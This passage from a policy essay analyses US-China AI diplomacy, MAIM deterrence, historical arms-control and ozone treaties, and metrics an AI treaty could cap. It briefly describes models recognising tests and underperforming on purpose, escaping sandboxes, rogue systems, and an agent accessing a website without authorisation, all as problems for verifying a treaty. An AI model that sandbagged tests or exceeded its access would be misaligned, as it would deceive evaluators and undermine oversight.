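Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, spoke at the same Security Council meeting as Kratsios and took nearly the opposite position. He called for a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency plans. He also wanted countries to give development and security equal weight, and accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority, according to the Russian technology site CNews, which cites Politico. These views are compatible with supporting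 safety rules in general while rejecting any that would lock in the current ranking of countries.

None of the measures Fu named would limit how capable a Chinese model could become, and under a consensus system China could block any that did. Other official statements suggest that Beijing has high ambitions for AI. Under China's latest five-year plan, the country is to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", according to The Straits Times.

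Beijing also objects to limits it never agreed to. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules.

Global Times belongs to the Communist Party, and its commentary is often sharper than what diplomats say. It attacked Dario Amodei's pacing plan as an attempt to curb China. That view may reflect official thinking, but it doesn't commit the government to refusing such a deal. China Daily, another state newspaper, took a milder line in October and gave most of its space to American experts who want small, practical steps.

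### Reducing misunderstandings first

Erica Lonergan recommends roughly those small steps. She argues that both governments want military AI for some of the same reasons they fear it. Its speed would be an advantage in war, but could also push two nuclear powers into a crisis neither intended. Unlike an arms control treaty, confidence-building measures would not require them to give up any of that advantage.

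Lonergan looks to the Cold War for precedents. Ashford (2021), in *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals*, recounts how the superpowers began small after the Berlin and Cuban crises, setting up the hotline in 1963 and later agreeing on a code of conduct for encounters between their navies. Before the hotline, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages by telegraph. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Christian Ruhl retells the Soviet ambassador's story of praying that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. Leaders later used the hotline during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ruhl also points to a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. It is perhaps the closest precedent for AI because it required each government to tell the other at once about an accident that might set off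 a nuclear weapon.

The Stimson Center, a security think tank, doubts that this history will repeat itself. The American and Soviet governments reached their agreements while relations were improving and their arsenals were roughly equal, and neither is true of the United States and China. The objection is weaker for the hotline than for the later agreements, because Washington and Moscow set up the hotline within a year of nearly going to war. A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) supports such measures but concedes that successful ones have been rare. Lonergan herself expects the technology and the state of relations to create problems that Cold War diplomats did not face.

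According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, one government could use an AI incident channel to warn the other that it has detected a rogue AI somewhere in the world, or that its own system has done something the other could mistake for an attack. Technical staff could exchange warnings about a rogue system over several hours, but a warning about an apparent attack might have to arrive in minutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

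The threshold for a call also affects how often officials would use the channel and how much they would disclose. Under Paul Triolo's low threshold, an agent's unauthorised access to a website, officials would get plenty of practice but might reveal a lot about their companies' failures. Kyle Chan's higher threshold, serious physical or economic harm, would produce few calls, so the channel might go unused until a real crisis. Chan has since proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, including incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Officials could discuss the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, without giving away much. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would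 staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose building a permanent institution around the line. Its officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write notification procedures, and review each incident afterwards. They model it on an existing arrangement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss maritime safety. They conclude from such precedents that talks survive when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both governments benefit.

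Who attends the talks also matters. R Street objects that Beijing sent diplomats without technical training to the first round of AI talks, under President Biden, and that Washington has now put the Treasury Department in charge. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wants specialists to discuss problems that both countries face, such as how to test a model that can tell when it is being tested, or how to build a sandbox it cannot escape. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, would begin with the risk that terrorists and criminals might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

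James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same Brookings event as Chan and Sheehan that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He argued that the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data that negotiators would need. Dialogue could help with both problems, so it is a good place to start. But an incident channel mostly helps after something has gone wrong. It would not stop a company from building a dangerous system, and if that system is an ASI, communicating afterward may not help.

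### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) offers a way to restrain the builders themselves without a treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Meta's Alexandr Wang. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* sums it up as meeting any state's aggressive pursuit of AI dominance with the threat of preventive sabotage. In outline, the argument is this:

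1. A state that built superintelligence first might use it to dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger them all. Its rivals could not accept either.
2. They would have the means to stop it. A project of that size needs huge data centres and a great deal of electricity, and a rival could hack the training run, damage the power supply or, at worst, bomb the site.
3. The leading state knows this, so it holds back from an open bid for dominance.

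Deterrence doesn't require governments to trust each other or ratify anything, and the threat also applies to a government that would never sign a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine deterrence with investment in American chipmaking and tighter security to keep chips and models from terrorists.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because of timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. A government relying on MAIM would have to strike before the superintelligence existed, based on its spies' estimates of how close the project was. An underestimate would make the strike too late, while an overestimate might lead the government to bomb an ordinary data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. Deterrence therefore needs much of the same information as a treaty, but without inspectors to supply it. MIRI's draft treaty would also permit attacks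 on illegal projects, but its members would first have agreed on what was illegal.

Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* treats the same incentive as a danger. As a race to superintelligence nears its end, the country in second place has a strong reason to cripple the leading country's AI development by any means, including force. Whether that leads to caution or war depends on whether the leading country believes the threat and stops in time.

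Gradual progress is also hard to deter. If the United States and China both improved their models a little every month, neither might ever do anything dramatic enough to justify an air strike, and they could reach superintelligence together. The threat of sabotage might prevent a sudden dash by one country, but it does much less to stop a race in which all countries advance at a similar speed.

MAIM also fits badly with the administration's hope of winning the AI race. If Chinese leaders took Trump's talk of winning at face value, a large American lead would provoke them to sabotage American AI projects. To rely on this kind of deterrence, the US government would have to convince Beijing that it was not trying to win outright.

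### How far behind China is

Trump's "by a lot" doesn't quantify the American lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, gave one of the few estimates measured in months. It put the best American models "at least several months" ahead and called such figures uncertain. It projected that the lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months by 2028 if the United States enforced tighter export controls. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for those controls.

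According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures reported by China Daily, the best Chinese models trailed American models on benchmarks by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and only 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. The gap in computing power is much larger. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in the Korea Times, puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%.

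| Estimate of the gap | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| At least several months (Anthropic) | Analysts can tell when a Chinese model matches an earlier American one |
| 12 to 24 months by 2028 (Anthropic) | Washington stops chip smuggling, the use of foreign data centres and the copying of American models |
| 3% on benchmarks, down from 15% (Bloomberg Intelligence) | Test scores reflect the abilities that matter, and released models represent the best each country has |
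| Five times as much computing power (The Korea Times) | More chips eventually mean better models |

The first and third figures are less contradictory than they look, because two models that both score near the top of a test will differ little even if one came out months earlier. But the trend in the scores gives reason to doubt that the lead will last without further action. Anthropic says Chinese companies keep up by smuggling chips, renting American ones in South-East Asia and training on the outputs of American models. The November rules on remote access should make renting harder, so how much it mattered may become clearer over the next year.

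### What six or twelve months would allow

An American lead in AI could give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic let selected organisations use its Mythos model to find flaws in their own software, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If China took six months to build a comparable model, American companies would have six months to fix flaws before Chinese hackers could use that model.

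A country with a lead could also use it to slow down, but only once. If the United States is six months ahead and stops completely while China continues at its usual speed, China catches up in six months. If the United States works at half speed instead, China needs twelve months, because the gap shrinks by only half a month each month. In both cases, American researchers reach any given level of AI ability six months later than they otherwise would have. A twelve-month lead would double both catch-up times and the total delay.

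A six-month lead allows for only two or three of the waits that Amodei wants after a big advance, and covers at most half of the shortest period he hopes to spend studying current models. If the work takes many years, as some believe, neither lead is nearly long enough. If talks took as long as those on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a government that began to slow down when they started would lose its lead well before they ended.

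These calculations treat China's speed as independent of America's. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, they would also slow down when there was less to copy, and the lead would last longer.

The lead is therefore a good argument against slowing down alone or signing a deal that is easy to cheat on, but not against a limit that both countries keep. Deciding when to negotiate such a limit is harder. Anthropic thinks the prospects for engaging China on safety are best when America is far ahead, which is a reason to wait if the lead is growing. If the lead is shrinking, as the benchmarks suggest, the United States has more to offer now than it will have later.

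### Agreement without trust

Much of the case against binding limits rests on the belief that the United States and China do not trust each other enough to agree to them. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering agency, accepts that this trust is lacking but thinks the two countries could still make a deal. She argues that a country will hold back only if it is confident that its rival is doing the same, but that this confidence doesn't have to come from goodwill. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has similarly argued that pacing requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

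Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs that a dangerous ability is approaching faster than the safeguards against it, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. These signs might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. When the signs appeared, developers would have to slow or pause particular kinds of work before the ability arrived.

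Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is the sensible choice. If inspectors caught half of all violations, and a cheat who was caught gained nothing, the penalty would have to be as large as the gain from successful cheating to deter it. If they caught one in five, it would have to be four times as large. Few penalties could match the gain from being first to build a superintelligence that its builder could control, and the winner might be too powerful to punish. The system would therefore have to catch cheats early, which is a good reason to use warning signs that appear well before the danger.

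The threshold for a slowdown would be hard to set. Leading companies have already automated so much of their work that a strict threshold for automated research might require a slowdown on the day the agreement took effect. Governments could avoid this with a looser threshold, but it might trigger the slowdown too late. Each government would also suspect the other of hiding the relevant figures, most of which are held by private companies.

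Officials in the two governments' new dialogue could start by agreeing on a few warning signs and telling each other when one appeared, which would not bind either side. If the signs proved reliable, the governments could later add a duty to slow down. R Street wants the United States to guard against this kind of drift from talks into commitments.

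## Do narrow treaties grow into broad ones?

R Street and supporters of red lines both expect governments that accept a small commitment to find the next one easier. R Street fears this, and the supporters are counting on it. Governments have tried to build on small commitments to control poison gas, germs, nuclear tests, missiles, refrigerants and carbon dioxide, and sometimes it has worked. It took five years for the ozone agreements to go from a promise of research to a planned worldwide phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, and 68 years to get from a ban on using chemical weapons to a ban on owning them.

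| Subject | First agreement | Later steps | Years since the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1925: ban on use | 1972: ban on possession | 47 |
| Chemical weapons | 1925: ban on use | 1993: ban on possession | 68 |
| Nuclear tests | 1963: ban on all but underground tests | 1996: ban on all tests, still not in force | 33 |
| Ozone | 1985: framework without limits | 1987: production of the main chemicals to be halved; 1990: to end | 2 and 5 |
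| US-Soviet nuclear arms | 1972: limits on missile launchers and missile defences | 1987: one class of missile abolished; 1991: cuts in long-range weapons | 15 and 19 |
| Climate | 1992: framework without binding targets | 1997: binding targets for rich countries; 2015: self-chosen targets for all | 5 and 23 |
| Autonomous weapons | None | None | 13 years since states agreed to talk |

The table uses dates of adoption or signature, which makes some of the later steps look faster than they were. The 1997 climate protocol, for example, took another seven years to enter into force. The table also mixes different kinds of growth. An agreement can forbid more things, require larger cuts or bind more countries, and the climate agreements brought in more countries partly by becoming less strict.

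### Gas and germs

Gas caused over a million casualties in the First World War, including more than 100,000 deaths. The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned the use of gas and "bacteriological methods" in war but left governments free to make and stockpile such weapons. Many governments joined only with reservations. A typical one, quoted in The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), said the ban applied only towards other members and lapsed if an enemy or its allies broke it. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, such reservations reduced the ban to a promise not to use the weapons first. A conference that met from 1932 to 1937 tried and failed to ban production and stockpiling too.

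After the Second World War, diplomats dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, often within plans for general disarmament, and made no progress. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. The U.S. Department of State's history of the resulting treaty, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, records the argument that followed. The Soviet representative warned that a separate treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The Americans replied that many countries kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and would not give them up without reliable assurance about their rivals, whereas biological weapons were an easier problem and did not have to wait. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons unilaterally in November 1969, the Soviet Union changed its position in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention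 opened for signature in April 1972.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for the red-lines strategy, because negotiators deliberately agreed the easier ban first and wrote a commitment to pursue the harder one into the treaty. The preamble calls the convention "a first possible step", and Article IX obliges members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons in good faith. China, which did not sign, called the treaty a "sham" and criticised it for leaving out chemical weapons.

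The harder ban, on chemical weapons, took another twenty years. Talks made little progress until the 1980s, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, which credits an American draft of 1984 and the use of gas in the Iran-Iraq War with speeding them up. Walker (2022), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, gives some of the credit to the end of the Cold War. Unlike the 1972 treaty, the convention that opened for signature in January 1993 includes inspections of the civil chemical industry and a right to demand other inspections at short notice. Members strengthened it in 2018, after repeated chemical attacks in Syria, by setting up a team to identify who was responsible.

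Article IX probably helped to keep a chemical weapons ban on the agenda, but governments did not agree on one until a war and the end of the US-Soviet rivalry had changed what they wanted. The biological convention never gained a verification system. Its members began to study verification in 1991 and to negotiate over it in 1995, but the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001.

The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) argues that the 1925 ban laid the foundations for both later treaties. The argument has some merit, since armies find it easier to give up a weapon they are not supposed to use. But a promise not to strike first also gave them a reason to keep stocks for retaliation, which they did for decades. Similarly, the 2024 sentence on nuclear decisions rules out one use of AI but leaves both countries free to build whatever they like.

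### Tests and missiles

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. They could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground explosions, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered no more than three. That July the negotiators dropped underground tests and settled the rest in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty covered the atmosphere, space and the sea, where each side could detect the other's explosions from outside its territory.

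The preamble to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty promised further talks on ending all nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Countries adopted a treaty banning all tests only in 1996, after the Cold War had ended and after countries without nuclear weapons had secured a promise of a full ban in return for extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The 1996 treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty may still have had some influence, since those three non-signatories are the only countries known to have tested in the 25 years after 1996.

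In May 1972, US-Soviet missile talks produced a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year freeze on the number of launchers. The freeze, called the Interim Agreement, is a useful precedent for anyone planning an interim deal on AI. It limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries fitted more warheads to each missile. Its replacement, signed in 1979, never entered into force, but the two governments observed limits informally until the United States abandoned them in 1986.

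Deeper agreements came after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. He accepted inspections that earlier leaders had refused, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a class of weapons. A 1991 treaty then cut long-range forces. Much of this arms control has since ended. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of cheating, left the 1987 treaty in 2019. The last limits on long-range weapons expired in February 2026 with no treaty to replace them. Plans that treat each stage as secure once governments reach it should allow for such reversals.

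### Ozone and climate

The ozone and climate agreements both began with a *framework convention*, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to do the same for AI. The approach appeals because governments can agree on general aims while they still disagree about the science.

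In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised research and cooperation on the ozone layer but no cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required rich countries to halve their CFC production and consumption by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to end both by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. A 2016 amendment extended the treaty to some of the replacement chemicals, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

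Climate negotiators copied the design. They agreed on a framework in 1992 and then on the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set binding targets only for rich countries. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew when it was going to miss its target. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country has a target, but each one chooses its own. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

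The two sequences had much the same legal form, so form can't explain why one ended CFC production and the other has so far failed to reduce emissions. The CFC business was small, and a few chemical companies dominated it. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply and could expect to sell the replacements. By contrast, almost every industry burned fossil fuels, and in 1997 the alternatives cost much more.

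### What helped agreements to widen

| Step | Could governments do without it? | Recent shock | How members check | Reward for joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes, they had other weapons | None comparable | No inspections | Small |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Yes, they had other weapons | Gas attacks in the Iran-Iraq War | Inspections of industry | Trade in restricted chemicals |
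| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Yes, they had other missiles | No single event | Inspections and satellites | The rival disarms too |
| All nuclear tests, 1996 | Partly, with computer simulation | Protests against French tests in 1995 | Worldwide sensors | Small |
| CFCs, 1987 to 1990 | Yes, with new chemicals | Antarctic ozone hole | Reported production | Trade, then financial help |
| Greenhouse gases, 1997 | Only at high cost | None comparable | Reported emissions | Small |

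Substitutes seem to matter most. Governments gave up biological weapons, chemical weapons and medium-range missiles while they still had other ways to fight, and they gave up CFCs when industry could make alternatives. Having few producers also helps but isn't enough, since only a handful of states had nuclear weapons and the full test ban still came 33 years after the partial one.

Verification made the chemical and missile treaties possible, but governments signed the biological convention without it because most thought the weapons had little military value. The Soviet government disagreed, and the convention did not stop its weapons programme. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that high compliance often means a treaty requires little more than its members would have done anyway. Full compliance with a first agreement may therefore be weak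 evidence that governments would comply with a more demanding one.

Shocks seem to work best when diplomats are already negotiating. Talks on a CFC protocol were under way when scientists found the ozone hole. The chemical weapons negotiations lasted twelve years by UNODA's count, so they had already begun when Iraq started using gas on a large scale. Rewards matter most for countries that contribute little to the problem but could undermine the solution. The Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, helped pay for their transition.

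Six steps are too few to show which condition was responsible, especially since several conditions were usually present at once. But they make it seem unlikely that the first agreement was enough by itself.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The hardest test for AI red lines is the proposed one on autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Governments have been discussing it since 2013. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. They did agree to ban blinding lasers in 1995. But when talks on landmines stalled, frustrated governments left and wrote the Ottawa Convention outside the UN process, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer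 robots'* (2026).

Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and governments then set up a formal group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the convention's review conference in December 2021, most countries wanted treaty negotiations but did not get them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel. China was among the 40 countries then calling for new law, though only for a ban on use, the same limit as in 1925.

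The experts adopted another report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two timetables that had been proposed by then. Seven countries wanted a draft protocol in 2027 after 25 days of talks, while Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

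The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines. A clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the text was weakened during the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty supporter, traces the changes almost hour by hour. By about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed an "instrument" rather than a protocol, though one that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed.

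Governments finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts will recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes harsher criticism from campaigners, one of whom called the deal a "nothing burger".

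This is a small advance, because the members have agreed for the first time to write an instrument of some kind, and to do so in two years rather than the five that Washington wanted. But Russia and the United States can still block a binding text in 2028, fifteen years after the process began. In the same week, Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, while American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a legal rule on a closely related subject. A red line that a leader accepts in conversation may therefore be far from becoming a treaty.

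Human Rights Watch and Løvold recommend negotiating outside the CCW, as the landmine campaigners did. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 is much stricter than anything the CCW could have agreed on, and it seems to have influenced some countries that did not join. WGCU notes that the United States never ratified it but over time stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. However, Russia, China and India also stayed out, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. Willing countries could agree on a strict AI treaty in the same way, but without the United States and China it would not bind the companies most likely to build superintelligence.

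### Does a partial agreement delay a full one?

Some opponents of small steps think such steps do harm, because an agreement that deals with part of a problem can remove the pressure to deal with the rest. The best evidence is the partial test ban of 1963. Public anger about nuclear testing in the late 1950s was largely about fallout, the radioactive dust that turned up in milk and children's teeth. The treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground, where they spread far less fallout. Both countries then carried out more tests than they had before it.

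The historian Paul Boyer described the fall in public concern about nuclear war in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). In 1959, 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem, but by the mid-1960s only 16% did. Boyer thought the treaty had given people the illusion that the danger had shrunk, though he also blamed other causes, including the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. The treaty also strengthened supporters of testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed it on condition that the country kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests, so the partial ban came with a commitment to continue tests that a full ban would have stopped.

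Whether the partial ban delayed a full one depends on what would have happened without it. Negotiators had already spent nearly five years on a full ban and were still arguing about inspections. If they had held out for it, the most likely result in 1963 was no treaty and more fallout. Public pressure might eventually have forced a compromise on inspections, though nobody can know. The senators who wanted safeguards for a partial ban were unlikely to welcome a full one. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, later regretted the failure to win a full ban, though he had also seen how far apart the two governments were.

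Attempts to start with a broad agreement have a worse record. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of all dangerous nuclear activity under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The superpowers' 1962 plans for general disarmament also failed. Those plans covered chemical and biological weapons, and agreement came only after Britain separated the two. The Soviet warning about that separation did not clearly come true. The United States had stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 and did not start again until 1987, although both it and the Soviet Union kept huge stocks.

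The test ban is still a useful warning about which part of a problem to solve first, because it removed the harm that voters could see and left the arms race going. An AI agreement on sexual images of children, surveillance and killer robots could do something similar, since most people notice those uses but few can see a company automating its research. Campaigners who care about ASI therefore have good reason to want self-improvement on the first list of red lines, though not to oppose protecting children.

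### How far AI resembles these cases

Advanced AI has some of the features that helped earlier agreements widen. A few companies build the leading models, much as a few made CFCs, and even fewer firms can supply the chips. Two governments matter far more than the rest, as in the missile talks. MIRI's plan to keep chips from countries outside its treaty resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

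Institutions can also sometimes take on larger tasks, which supports the hope that red lines would leave something useful behind. Scholefield and colleagues point out that governments approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956 and expanded its role twelve years later under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A substitute for ASI is much harder to find. A chemical company could replace one refrigerant with another and keep its customers. Supporters of a prohibition would still allow narrow AI, which might satisfy most AI users. But it wouldn't satisfy a government that expected ASI to give it lasting military superiority, or a company that had raised its money by promising to build ASI. In this respect AI looks more like fossil fuels than CFCs, with the added problem that whoever builds ASI first may expect to keep most of the gains.

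The Hugging Face break-in was something of a shock, and within about ten weeks it had helped produce the Call for Control. But governments had no treaty talks on loss of control under way for it to speed up. The break-in also killed nobody and left no measurable damage comparable to the ozone hole. Advocates who expect a worse incident have a fair argument for opening negotiations before it happens, even if governments aren't ready to conclude them.

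A deeper difference is that the earlier treaties mostly limited weapons or substances that people already had, whereas nobody has built ASI. Governments can ban things in advance, up to a point. They outlawed blinding lasers before these became common weapons. Walker explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers even undiscovered toxic chemicals because it defines a weapon by its purpose and does not rely on a list. But if the people who fear ASI are right, nobody could test one without endangering the world, as a chemist can when testing a new compound for toxicity. ASI's developers also expect the finished system to cure diseases and make their countries rich, benefits that no government expected from anthrax.

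The design of the first agreement can still make some difference. At Vienna in 1985, governments also called for a conference on a CFC protocol, if possible in 1987, and they held it that year. The biological weapons convention named chemical weapons as the next subject but set no deadline, and its members took twenty years to agree on a treaty. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend that an AI framework list its likely protocols at the start, with timelines for negotiating them. They worry that separate treaties on separate AI problems would otherwise leave the law fragmented. MIRI's six stages have no such timelines.

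A deadline doesn't guarantee agreement either. António Guterres wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, and 163 countries voted for negotiations, but Russia's delegates reportedly told the conference that they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

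## What a broader agreement would limit

The Montreal Protocol capped tonnes of CFCs, and the missile treaties capped launchers and missiles. Advanced AI has no equally obvious unit to cap. Negotiators who wanted to go beyond banning particular uses would need to limit something that inspectors can measure and that also tracks how dangerous a system is, but no single quantity meets both requirements well.

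| What the agreement limits | How someone would measure it | What it misses | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Orders, contracts and records of what a system did | Systems that act without instructions | Have a person approve every decision |
| Tested abilities | Scores on set tasks, after training | Abilities nobody thought to test | Let the model do badly on the tests |
| Training compute | Number of chips × speed × time | Better algorithms | Add training to an existing model |
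| Speed of computation | Number and type of linked chips | Long, slow training runs | Spread the work over several sites |
| Research topics | Interviews, papers and the methods found in training runs | Small groups working privately | Describe the work as part of a permitted product |
| AI's share of AI research | Company records of staff, AI agents and computing power | Fast progress by people | Have people sign off on the AI's work |
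| Perplexity | How well a model predicts a text it has not seen | Gains from later training | Make the model predict that text slightly worse |

Limits on how AI is used do little about an ASI that acts on its own, and they can also be burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that every business using AI has to comply with these limits, which discourages adoption and so hurts developers too. They also object to rules aimed at models, because more and more of a system's ability comes from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. This objection also applies to most of the other limits in the table.

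### Tested abilities

A capability threshold comes closest to the actual concern, which is what a model can do, but capabilities are hard to test reliably. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's score, and that evaluators can't foresee every dangerous ability.

Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that AI companies used to quote, GPT-3 led in 2020 with 43.9%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and a treaty limit set at 95% would never have restricted anything.

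Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but not help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti favours tests that would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help.

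The first half of that argument has weakened. Models can now sometimes recognise a test, and a developer facing a limit would have a reason to let its model underperform. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, describes how quickly models are passing the tests that once showed what they could not do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report the same trend for the abilities that matter most to self-improvement in their post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

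One remedy is to combine many tests into a single score, as Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. This makes it harder to cheat on any one test, but a point on the index does not represent a fixed amount of capability. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130. This matters little for a ceiling, which only requires evaluators to rank models correctly, but it matters a lot for a speed limit, because "no more than ten points a year" could be strict at one level and generous at another.

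### Training compute and the published thresholds

Compute caps avoid most of these difficulties because an authority can apply them before training begins, but choosing the threshold is hard. *How to Catch a GPU*, a taxonomy published in July (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set thresholds. Besides MIRI's draft, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre).

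| Proposal | Bans training above (FLOP) | Monitors or licenses training above (FLOP) | Limits on speed (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | 10²² | Monitoring above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Ban above 10¹⁹, licence above 10¹⁷ |
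| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Ban above 10²⁰, licence above 10¹⁸ |

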